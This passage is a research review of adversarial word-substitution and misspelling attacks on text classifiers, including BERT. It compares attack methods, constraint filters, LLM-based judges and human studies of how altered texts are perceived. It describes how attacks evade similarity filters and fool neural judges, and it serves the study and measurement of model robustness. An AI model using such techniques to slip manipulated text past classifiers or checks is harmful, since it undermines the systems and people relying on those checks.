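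| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Attack success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Most of TextFooler's previously successful attacks no longer succeeded, although the Yelp texts still fell just short of the required rating of 4. Workers also found it harder to tell real MR texts from computer-altered ones. Their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where random guessing would give 50%.

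The appendix shows ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded in nine and TFAdjusted in one, where it changed "clever bits" to "clever traits". Several of TextFooler's nine successes look invalid or nearly so. One replaced "impossible" with "conceivable", and another changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

Filters also made a much larger difference than the search method. Morris and colleagues ran both searches with both sets of filters on MR:

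| Filters | TextFooler's search | Genetic algorithm's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the filters moved it by at least 80. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic algorithm. TextFooler's advantage evidently came from its looser filters, since the genetic algorithm's search does slightly better with either set of filters.

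### Which filter blocks the attacks

To find out which filter mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time from TFAdjusted and ran the attack again.

| Filter removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| sentence vectors | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
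| word vectors | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

The two meaning filters account for most of the drop in attack success, and the word-vector filter accounts for more of it than the sentence-vector filter. Without the word-vector filter, the attack succeeded slightly more often on IMDB than the original TextFooler, which had a success rate of 85.0%. It could do so because it then had no minimum word-vector similarity, while TextFooler requires 0.5. The sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar check therefore did almost nothing to stop the attack by themselves.

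The grammar check added very little, but the experiment measures only what each filter blocks after the other two have run. The grammar check's small effect could mean that strict meaning filters leave little ungrammatical text to reject, or that LanguageTool misses much of the ungrammatical text that remains.

### Few candidates are synonyms in the right sense

Chiang and Lee examined the individual replacements, starting with those made by PWWS, which uses WordNet synonyms. In 4,140 successful attacks on a news classifier, PWWS replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. In a story about a poisoned politician, for example, PWWS changed "analyzed his blood" to "analyzed his lineage".

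They then used three common methods to generate 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced in the same kind of news story. The table shows the average number of candidates of each type.

| Source of the 30 words | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Another form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearest word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
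| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

When the word was masked, BERT proposed a synonym with the right sense only about once in every 12 lists of suggestions, and an antonym nearly as often. A filter for this method therefore has to reject almost all the suggestions.

Chiang and Lee treat nearly all the other candidates as invalid, which is too strict if a valid substitution is one that keeps the correct label. The labels in the news task are broad topics, so the story with "lineage" in place of "blood" is still world news. The counts show that these methods rarely substitute synonyms, but they are weaker evidence of how often the methods change the correct label. No one checked the "anything else" column by hand.

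Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity between word vectors separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all possible similarity thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. A perfect filter scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5.

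| Right-sense synonyms against | Area |
|---|---|
| antonyms | 0.980 |
| random rare words | 0.919 |
| random common words | 0.900 |
| wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter rejects antonyms almost perfectly because these word vectors were adjusted to push antonyms apart. It barely separates the two kinds of synonym, as expected of a filter that compares words without their context. The last result, below 0.5, means that "voted" tends to score closer to "vote" than a true synonym does, so raising the threshold favors wrong inflections over good synonyms.

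Sentence vectors did not make up for this. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per story with words of a single type, then used USE to measure how similar the result was to the original. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and wrong-sense synonyms scored about as high as right-sense ones. Even with random common words, the score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks set their minimum score at about 0.85 or lower.

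An encoder trained on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did, but still could not tell the two kinds of synonym apart. Morris and colleagues used an encoder with similar training, so TFAdjusted may handle antonyms better than the USE results suggest.

### Grammatical text or a weak checker?

To test LanguageTool directly, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and changed verbs to wrong forms. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, and LanguageTool flagged an average of 0.97 errors per text, about 22% of the number introduced. It missed "IBM to hires even more new workers", although it had caught "want to knew" in the earlier study. The news texts run headlines and sentences together, which may make them harder to check than ordinary prose.

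As a result, when TFAdjusted attacked BERT on news stories, 43.2% of its replacements were other forms of the same word, compared with 5.0% for TextFooler. In one story about Venezuela, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and the text referred to turmoil in the "world oil marketed", though both changes had passed all three filters.

TFAdjusted's results table has a row of zeros because LanguageTool was both the filter and the measure. The 0% means only that the texts contained no added errors LanguageTool could detect. LanguageTool did find added errors in 61.2% of TextFooler's Yelp texts. Its effect as a filter was small, most likely because strict meaning filters had already removed most of the errors it can detect, while letting through wrong inflections that it often misses.

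How much a grammatical error matters depends on the purpose of the test. "World oil marketed" is ungrammatical, but the story's topic has not changed, so its label is still valid. A tester can count this perturbation if the test requires only valid labels, but not if it requires natural prose.

Strict thresholds can also reject good perturbations. The word-vector filter gives many true synonyms lower scores than wrong inflections, so a threshold of 0.90 probably discards some replacements that a reader would accept. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym substitution when the changes must preserve meaning and grammar, but the low success rates apply only to the changes that pass the filter. BERT might do worse on the full set of valid changes.

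### Negation and sentence vectors

Sentence encoders have improved since 2020, but recent work still finds that they respond weakly to negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* and other studies call this "negation blindness". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence stating that funding "may be available" for a program. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless change also accepts the negation.

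The weakness may come more from cosine similarity than from the network. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity distinguished synonyms from antonyms poorly, even though a simple classifier could tell them apart using the same models' internal activations. Cosine similarity combines every feature of the vectors into one number, so a feature that marks opposites has little effect if the others agree. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to fix the weakness by training encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model.

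Texts that have changed meaning or make no sense can therefore still receive high similarity scores. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used a masked language model to alter claims so that fact-checking classifiers would misclassify them. From the successful versions of each claim, they kept the one with the highest score from BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate similarity. Against their most robust classifier, the average score was 0.84 out of 1. People who checked a sample, nearly all of it from attacks on that classifier, judged that 7% of the texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

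Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked language model caused the changes in meaning, and they attribute much of the nonsense to their attack's word deletions.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use large language models to check whether perturbations are acceptable, often alongside older measures. *LBA* (2026) reports USE similarity, GPT-2 perplexity and grammar errors, then has GPT-4o classify each altered text to check whether the original label still applies. This checks validity more directly than similarity does, but GPT-4o can itself misclassify a text.

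Another approach tests entailment in both directions. "The food was terrible" entails "The food was not good", but the reverse does not hold, so the two are not equivalent. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, require entailment in both directions before they count a reworded question as equivalent. Some of their attacks generate thousands of candidates, too many for a language model to judge, so these attacks use cosine similarity during the search and apply the entailment test only to the results. The search also cannot learn to exploit the entailment test, because it gets no feedback from it.

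Models that judge grammar do well on ordinary errors and poorly on difficult ones. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked 53 models whether sentences in 30 languages contained an error, and scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance. On ordinary errors written by linguists, the models they rechecked scored 0.68 to 0.94. On sentences that linguists had chosen for fooling other models, the best score was 0.36, and the models missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences.

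An attack resembles that selection process because its search keeps whatever passes the filter. But word substitution errors, such as "want to knew", are usually cruder than the linguists' examples. A judge's accuracy during an attack probably falls between the two results.

*Explain-then-Process* (2025) found in preliminary tests that models shown a single sentence tended to call it grammatical, so the researchers showed the grammatical and ungrammatical versions together and varied their order. Robustness testers could improve their checks by doing the same, which is easy because they always have the original text.

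Evidence on meaning is mixed. Burkert and colleagues had three language models and three professional linguists rate how well 300 English sentences kept their meaning after translation into another language and back. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.78, while pairs of linguists correlated at about 0.71. Averaging removes some individual error, so the comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are, but the three models together were a reasonable substitute for people on this task.

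Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, got worse results from two judges on small, targeted edits. In one set, people had rewritten 210 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, and according to human labels the opinion of the service stayed the same. Just 41% of the edits passed the check, which required both judges to agree that only the food opinion had changed and that the text was still fluent.

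The judges also accepted edits that they should probably have rejected. Klein asked a model to add or remove negations in product reviews without changing the opinion, for instance by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two other language models reread the accepted edits and judged that 12–22% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. Klein also reports only poor to moderate agreement among the original judges.

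Testers can check a judge by including edits that they know change the meaning. Tran did this with Llama-3.3-70B, which rated meaning as preserved in 74% of word-level perturbations on average, but in only 15% of a control group designed to change the content. The judge can therefore tell large changes from small ones. Detecting a small edit that changes the meaning, such as replacing "not good" with "not bad", is a harder test.

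Judges that resemble the tested model create another problem. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points out that in grammar tests, if the validating model and the tested model prefer the same sentences, validation selects items on the outcome the benchmark is supposed to measure. The same could happen in robustness testing. Suppose a harmless rewording of a negative review makes both the judge and the tested model classify it as positive. The judge would then wrongly reject the rewording as label-changing, and the attack success rate would omit the tested model's mistake.

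### Attacking the filters

A neural network used as a filter can be fooled like any other. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a small change to a text raises a language model's score for it from 9.3 to 10. Morris (2020) points out that when an altered text passes the filter and changes the classifier's answer, either model may be wrong. Morris calls the text a first-order adversarial example if the filter was right to accept it and the classifier erred. A second-order adversarial example fools the filter, whatever the classifier does.

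In one case, the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side" entails the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down". Changing the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down" changes the classifier's prediction to "contradiction", which is correct. USE gives the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so a typical attack would count this correct prediction as an error.

To measure how often this can happen, Morris attacked the filters directly. The attack replaces words with antonyms from WordNet, and succeeds if it changes at least γ words while the similarity S stays at or above the threshold ε:

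S(x, x′) ≥ ε and number of words changed ≥ γ

Morris set γ to 3, so that the meaning would almost certainly change, and used GPT-2 to reject antonyms that were much less probable than the words they replaced. A separate attack used the same similarity filter but replaced words with synonyms to fool a classifier. Morris ran both attacks at many thresholds and plotted the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack. The area under this curve, rescaled from 0 to 1, is high if the filter admits many synonym attacks before it admits antonym attacks.

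Across three datasets and three classifiers, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) scored 0.38 to 0.73. BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, scored 0.29 to 0.59 and did worse than USE in all nine cases. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be genuine classifier errors.

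That conclusion is too favorable to the attacks. Morris counts every success of the synonym attack as first-order, but its replacements come from WordNet. Chiang and Lee later found that three-quarters of such replacements in PWWS's attacks used the wrong sense, so some of these successes must have changed the meaning too. The antonym attack also had to change three words, even though changing one is enough to turn "not good" into "not bad".

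However, a second-order example does not always change the correct label. One review in the experiment predicts that young science fiction fans "will stomp away in disgust". The antonym attack changed the fans from young to old and altered other words, but kept the reference to disgust. USE gave the two versions a score of 0.92, which is wrong if the score is meant to reflect meaning. But both reviews are negative, and the classifier labeled the altered one correctly.

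BERTScore's poor result also shows why filters need to be tested with a search for harmful changes. Before the attacks, Morris had compared the two filters on fixed sets of sentence pairs. BERTScore was better than USE at recognizing paraphrases among pairs that share most of their words, and at telling synonym swaps from antonym swaps. A filter for word substitution needs both abilities, but BERTScore still let through more harmful changes than USE did when the attacks searched for them.

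## What human readers make of altered texts

Filters only estimate whether an altered text has kept its meaning, grammar and label, so some researchers ask people instead. They usually ask which label fits, whether the meaning has survived, whether there are new grammar errors, and whether a computer has altered the text. An altered text can pass one of these checks and fail another. Changing "The food was not good" to "The food was not bad" keeps the sentence grammatical but reverses its negative label. Deleting "was" makes it ungrammatical, though the label still fits.

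### A survey of nine substitution methods

Most papers that introduced attacks had tested the altered texts on fewer than ten readers, or on none. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 adults. They used nine word-substitution methods to attack sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and kept the altered reviews that fooled the classifier and were no longer than 50 words.

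Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time and in random order, without seeing two versions of the same review. For each, they chose a label, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered reviews and tried to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four reviews with the originals.

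Participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. They thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. Many of the altered reviews therefore lacked validity, naturalness or both.

The 28.1% of altered reviews that readers labeled differently is not the share that lost validity, because readers also mislabel ordinary reviews. Suppose that an altered review either keeps its sentiment or reverses it, and that readers misjudge the sentiment 11.2% of the time in both cases. If v is the share that keeps its sentiment, then

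0.888v + 0.112(1 − v) = 0.719

which gives v = 78%, so 22% of the altered reviews would be invalid. If the invalid reviews had instead lost all clear sentiment, leaving readers to guess, the same calculation would put their share at 44%. The attacks both reverse and garble sentiment, so the true figure probably lies somewhere in between.

Half of the reviews in the first part were altered, and readers correctly told altered from unaltered reviews about 69% of the time. Morris and colleagues found almost the same accuracy in their smaller survey.

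The 60.3% figure is probably higher than it would be for these methods' typical output. Readers became more suspicious as the number of changed words rose, and Dyrmishi and colleagues chose reviews to cover a wide range of edit sizes. More than a quarter of the altered reviews in the first part had 35–40% of their words changed. By comparison, TextFooler changed an average of 16.7% in Jin and colleagues' tests on short film reviews.

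The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the original label. This may be because changing one word, such as replacing "good" with "bad", can reverse a review's sentiment, while several poor synonyms may leave it intact.

When participants knew how many words had been replaced, they found 52% of the replacements. They would have found about half as many by picking at random, since roughly a quarter of the words in these reviews were replacements.

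### Good grammar, wrong label

The two methods that added the fewest grammar errors were also the worst at keeping the label. The table's figures for grammar and meaning come from the side-by-side comparison, and the others come from reviews shown to participants one at a time.

| Method | Uses a masked language model | Readers gave original label | Readers saw added grammar errors | Judged computer-altered | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
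|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | yes | 55.4% | 16.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| BAE | yes | 55.4% | 29.0% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | yes | 71.1% | 55.4% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PSO | no | 63.5% | 39.1% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| PWWS | no | 74.8% | 48.0% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | no | 84.2% | 34.5% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | no | 85.9% | 50.5% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
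| Kuleshov | no | 86.8% | 43.9% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| IGA | no | 87.5% | 47.0% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |

Readers guessing between two labels would pick the original half the time, so 55.4% is a very poor result. Readers could still understand CLARE's reviews, which were the second clearest, but the reviews often expressed a different opinion from the original. TextFooler usually kept the label but added grammar errors to half of its reviews.

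These results fit how the methods choose words. CLARE's selection rule favors words that reverse the sentiment, while TextFooler mostly avoids antonyms but doesn't check whether a word fits the sentence.

BERT-Attack also uses a masked language model, yet readers saw added errors in 55.4% of its reviews, more than for any other method. Using context does not guarantee good grammar. One likely reason for the errors is that BERT-Attack lacks CLARE's minimum-probability rule, so it can use words that fit the sentence badly.

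LanguageTool's results had been very different in Li, Zhang and colleagues' test, where BERT-Attack and CLARE were almost equal on added errors. Both methods used the same similarity check in that test, which may explain part of the difference, but LanguageTool also misses errors that people notice. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7% of altered reviews, while readers reported new errors in 40.6%.

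The results for FGA and IGA, two versions of the genetic algorithm, are not fully comparable with the others because these two methods could change at most 20% of the words, while the other seven could change up to 40%. FGA's low suspicion score may be due as much to this limit as to its choice of words.

Participants thought that a computer had altered 86.8% of the altered reviews they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the 21.4% for unaltered reviews. A substitution that clearly expresses the wrong opinion can therefore pass as ordinary writing to a reader who has not seen the original.

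Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors do not make readers more suspicious, but this is doubtful. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" should mean that the reader saw no errors. Participants suspected 44.6% of the altered reviews for which they answered "yes" and 73.0% of those for which they answered "no". Taken literally, these answers suggest that errors do raise suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat "yes" as meaning that errors were present, which may be a coding mistake. The same mistake would explain why CLARE ranked worst for grammar when participants read its reviews alone but best when they compared them with the originals.

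Native speakers reported added errors in 45.0% of the reviews they compared, compared with 31.7% for people with limited working proficiency in English. The two groups were about equally likely to choose the original label. A study with few native speakers may therefore underestimate grammatical damage without misjudging validity.

### How often every substitution preserves the meaning

A whole-text rating does not show which substitutions caused the damage. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether individual substitutions preserved the meaning. The researchers took 100 word pairs from each of four methods' attacks on news stories and Yelp reviews, and another 100 pairs with 11 words of surrounding text.

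In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added a warning that two words can fit the same sentence without meaning the same thing. Without that warning, the survey might have counted words as synonyms because they fit the context, which is also why a masked language model can propose "bad" as a substitute for "good".

The table counts a substitution as acceptable if its average rating was above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree".

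| Method | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Acceptable, words alone | Acceptable, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

PWWS did nearly as well as TextFooler until workers saw the surrounding text. This supports Chiang and Lee's finding that most WordNet replacements are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. BAE did worst of the four, even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold.

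An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as preserving the meaning only if every replacement is acceptable. If q is the share of single substitutions that are acceptable and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, they estimate the share of attacks that preserve the meaning as

P = Σ p(i) · qⁱ

A TextFooler attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning. The chance falls to 5.8% (0.24²) for two words and 1.4% (0.24³) for three. Averaged over all successful attacks, however many words they change, the estimate is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

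Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the quality of each substitution is unrelated to that of the others in the same text. They are probably related, because some texts contain many words with close synonyms and others contain few. In an extreme case, where every attack changes three words and either all three replacements are acceptable or none is, 24% of attacks would preserve the meaning instead of 1.4%. The 96% figure is therefore less certain than it looks, but even in this case about three-quarters of attacks would change the meaning.

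Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous to the attacks. One plausible reason they give is that readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately.

Their other reason is weaker because it doesn't apply to attacks that change only one word. All the methods except PWWS pick the most similar successful replacement for the final change, so the earlier changes in a long attack should be worse than average. In a one-word attack, the only change is the final one, so it should be better than average. Attacks that change one or two words account for most of TextFooler's 4%, since longer ones have at most a 1.4% chance each. The estimate could therefore be too low for the shortest attacks.

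These figures are compatible with the finding that 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews kept their label, because the two studies measured different things. When TextFooler changed "emaciated flick" to "lanky flick", it changed what the reviewer said about the film, but the review was still negative. Hauser and colleagues would count that attack as a failure to preserve meaning, but it would be valid under a sentiment test.

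This matters for Hauser and colleagues' claim that BERT is robust. A classifier that calls the "lanky flick" review positive has made a real error, even if the wording is odd. They argue more convincingly that errors on such text reveal little about how BERT handles sensible synonyms.

### Misspellings usually keep the meaning

Character edits affect readers' labels much less than word substitutions do. In the tests of TextBugger and HotFlip, altering the texts lowered readers' accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with 17 points for word substitutions in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The studies used different texts and readers, but the gap is large. Readers can also usually work out words written with look-alike letters.

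Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compared misspellings with word substitutions in machine translation, where a text has no single label to preserve. They proposed that an attack should keep the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of its translation. If s is the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1, and d is the relative loss of translation quality,

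d = (quality before − quality after) / quality before

then an attack succeeds if s + d > 1. In other words, the translation must lose more than the source sentence did. If the translation does not get worse, d is 0.

Raters scored 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences from 0 to 5. A 5 meant essentially equal meaning in well-formed sentences, and a 4 meant equal meaning with some unnatural expressions. The scale separates unnatural wording from a change of meaning, whereas most surveys combine the two. It has no separate level for misspellings, and the raters received no instructions about typos.

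Michel and colleagues used these ratings to choose an automatic measure. chrF, which compares short runs of characters, correlated most strongly with the ratings, at 0.59. The more common measures METEOR and BLEU reached 0.44 and 0.42.

They then replaced three words per sentence with any words that harmed the translation, with words chosen from the ten whose vectors were nearest the original's, or with misspellings made by swapping inner letters. "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") became "interrogez faire cela?" ("interrogate do this?") with a nearby word and "Puorquoi faire cela ?" with a swap. The table shows the results for a word-based network translating French into English.

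| Replacement | Source similarity (s) | Loss of translation quality (d) | s + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 |
| nearby word | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |
| letter swap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |

Letter swaps were the only edits that consistently scored above 1 across the languages and networks tested. But chrF is biased toward them, because a misspelled word shares most of its characters with the original. For letter swaps, chrF's correlation with the human ratings was only 0.38. When Michel and colleagues used METEOR, substituting nearby words kept more of the source meaning than swapping letters in Czech and German, though not in French. They do not report the average human rating for each kind of edit, which would be the most direct comparison. The classification tests are therefore stronger evidence that readers understand misspelled text.

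### How suspicious each edit looks

A text can be easy to understand and still look tampered with. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked crowd workers to rate 3,015 short film reviews, including originals and versions altered by four methods. The scale ran from 1, "very confident" that a person wrote the text without computer alteration, to 5, "very confident" that a computer altered it.

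| Version | Average suspicion (1–5) |
|---|---|
| original | 2.05 |
| genetic algorithm (Alzantot and colleagues) | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| misspellings (Pruthi and colleagues) | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

The misspelled reviews looked more suspicious than TextFooler's, even though people often make typos. The number of edits may explain this, because the researchers let the misspelling method alter up to half of the words in a review. One misspelling, such as "gaced" for "graced", could be a person's mistake, but several in one sentence look stranger.

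BAE, the only one of the four that takes its replacement words from a masked language model, got the worst score. Dyrmishi and colleagues had found the reverse order: readers suspected 50.6% of BAE's reviews and 61.5% of TextFooler's. Tonni and colleagues could not explain the difference. It may come partly from sampling, because the earlier survey deliberately included many heavily altered reviews. There is little basis for saying which method's text looks more natural until someone tests both at the same edit size.

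The share of texts counted as suspicious also depends on the rating threshold researchers choose. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, workers suspected 27% of altered reviews and 17% of originals. If every rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. The gap is 10 points either way, much smaller than the 39 points in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The percentage of altered texts that readers suspect therefore means little without the figure for originals.

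Three workers rated each of 315 reviews, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers that a computer had altered most of the texts. The ratings rose slightly, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

Automatic similarity scores barely predicted suspicion. Of 11 measures, BLEURT had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at only −0.14. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict suspicion, which reached a correlation of 0.52, and used it as an extra filter for TextFooler. Workers preferred the filtered version in 18 of 23 pairs. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the filter had room to help.

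### Comparing a text with its original

Readers can be more critical when they see the original. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed workers TextFooler's output beside the original, with the changed words in color. They rated only 17% of the altered film reviews and 10% of the altered Trustpilot customer reviews as "very close" to the original.

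The researchers then looked for specific faults in 1,800 altered Trustpilot reviews. The average rating was 2.82 on a scale from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different").

| Fault | Reviews affected | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| wrong inflection or part of speech | 598 | 2.84 |
| changed name | 100 | 3.12 |
| foreign word | 22 | 2.78 |

Changed names, as when "the us and china" became "the us and porcelain" in one review, clearly affected the ratings, while the more common inflection errors had almost no effect. This makes sense because a reader can mentally correct a grammatical error such as a wrong ending but cannot recover the original meaning when "china" becomes "porcelain".

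The researchers added filters against all three faults and applied them to the 449 reviews with the worst ratings. Of these, 247 then received better ratings. Some of that improvement was probably chance, since most reviews had only one initial rating and workers often disagreed. Some of the reviews would have scored better on a second rating even without the filters.

### Longer texts and newer attacks

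Most of this evidence comes from short English texts, and much of it from sentiment analysis. People may read longer documents less closely. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, annotators with experience of academic writing tried to tell which papers BERT-Attack had altered and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When they knew a paper was altered and had to mark the most suspicious paragraph, they found the right place only 8% of the time. In the survey of short reviews, participants suspected 63.9% of BERT-Attack's output.

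A research paper gives readers far more text to search than a short review does, and its technical vocabulary may make odd substitutions less noticeable. BERT-Attack's changes may therefore be harder to spot in a paper, even though they produce poor grammar in short reviews. A change that readers miss can still alter the paper's claims.

The surveys of short texts also tested only word substitutions and misspellings. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a blog post about the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, notes that the work predates the recent surge in large language models, whose fluent text may look far less suspicious. If readers' suspicion depends mainly on clarity, whole-sentence rewrites should look more natural than the altered texts in these surveys, and readers will be less likely to notice when a rewrite has changed the label.

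## Who writes misspelled and ungrammatical text

Readers often notice that something is wrong with an altered text, even when they still label it correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that misspellings and broken grammar are a poor way to attack a real system, because a person can spot them and a spelling or grammar checker can flag or correct them before the text reaches the model. They conclude that a practical attack should be hard to notice, grammatical and faithful to the original meaning. They accept faulty text only for training models to be more robust.

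This is a good argument wherever someone checks text before a model reads it. A newspaper whose editors check every article will rarely give its classifier a sentence like "The food was not godo", so it learns little from a test full of such sentences.

But the argument depends on someone rejecting or repairing the text after noticing an error. Being noticed hurts an attacker who needs to go undetected. A customer who types "godo" in a negative review isn't an attacker, and the restaurant still wants to know that the food was bad. If a program has already counted the review as positive, it doesn't help that a person would have noticed the typo.

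### Real spelling errors

Researchers use the term "natural noise" for the errors and respellings that people produce. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared this noise with errors made by a program. They collected French errors from corrections to Wikipedia, German errors from Wikipedia and language learners, and Czech errors from essays by non-native speakers. In transcripts of TED talks, they then replaced every word for which they had a recorded error, which was 40–51% of the words in the test texts.

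These errors included grammatical mistakes as well as misspellings. Most of the French corrections involved accents, words that sound alike or wrong verb forms, and the Czech writers often used wrong inflections. Some errors produce another real word, as when a German writer puts "zieht" (pulls) for "sieht" (sees), so natural noise can also change the meaning of a text.

The program made simpler errors. It swapped two inner letters, replaced one letter with another next to it on the keyboard, or scrambled a word's letters. The table shows how well one character-based network translated the altered text into English. BLEU scores measure how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100.

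| Source language | Clean text | Natural errors | Letter swaps | Adjacent keys | All letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.5 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| German | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Czech | 26.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 |

Natural errors did the least damage, but they also affected the fewest words. The adjacent-key rule changed a letter in every word, so the table doesn't show that a single natural error is easier to handle than a generated one.

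Belinkov and Bisk also trained the network on each kind of error, to see whether one protects against the other. These are the results for German:

| Training text | Tested on clean text | Tested on adjacent keys | Tested on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| adjacent keys | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| natural errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| scrambled, adjacent keys and natural errors | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

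Training the network on only keyboard typos or only natural errors gave it no protection against the other kind, so it had to be trained on both.

The score of 34.6 for natural errors probably overstates how well the network handles them. The training and test errors came from the same list, which covers only 1,344 German words with an average of 2.5 errors each. The training text contained over a million replacements, so nearly every error on the list probably appeared many times, and the network could have memorized them.

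Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors and found that 34% followed the sound of the word, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out a letter, as in "Babysiter". None of their rules reproduced either kind.

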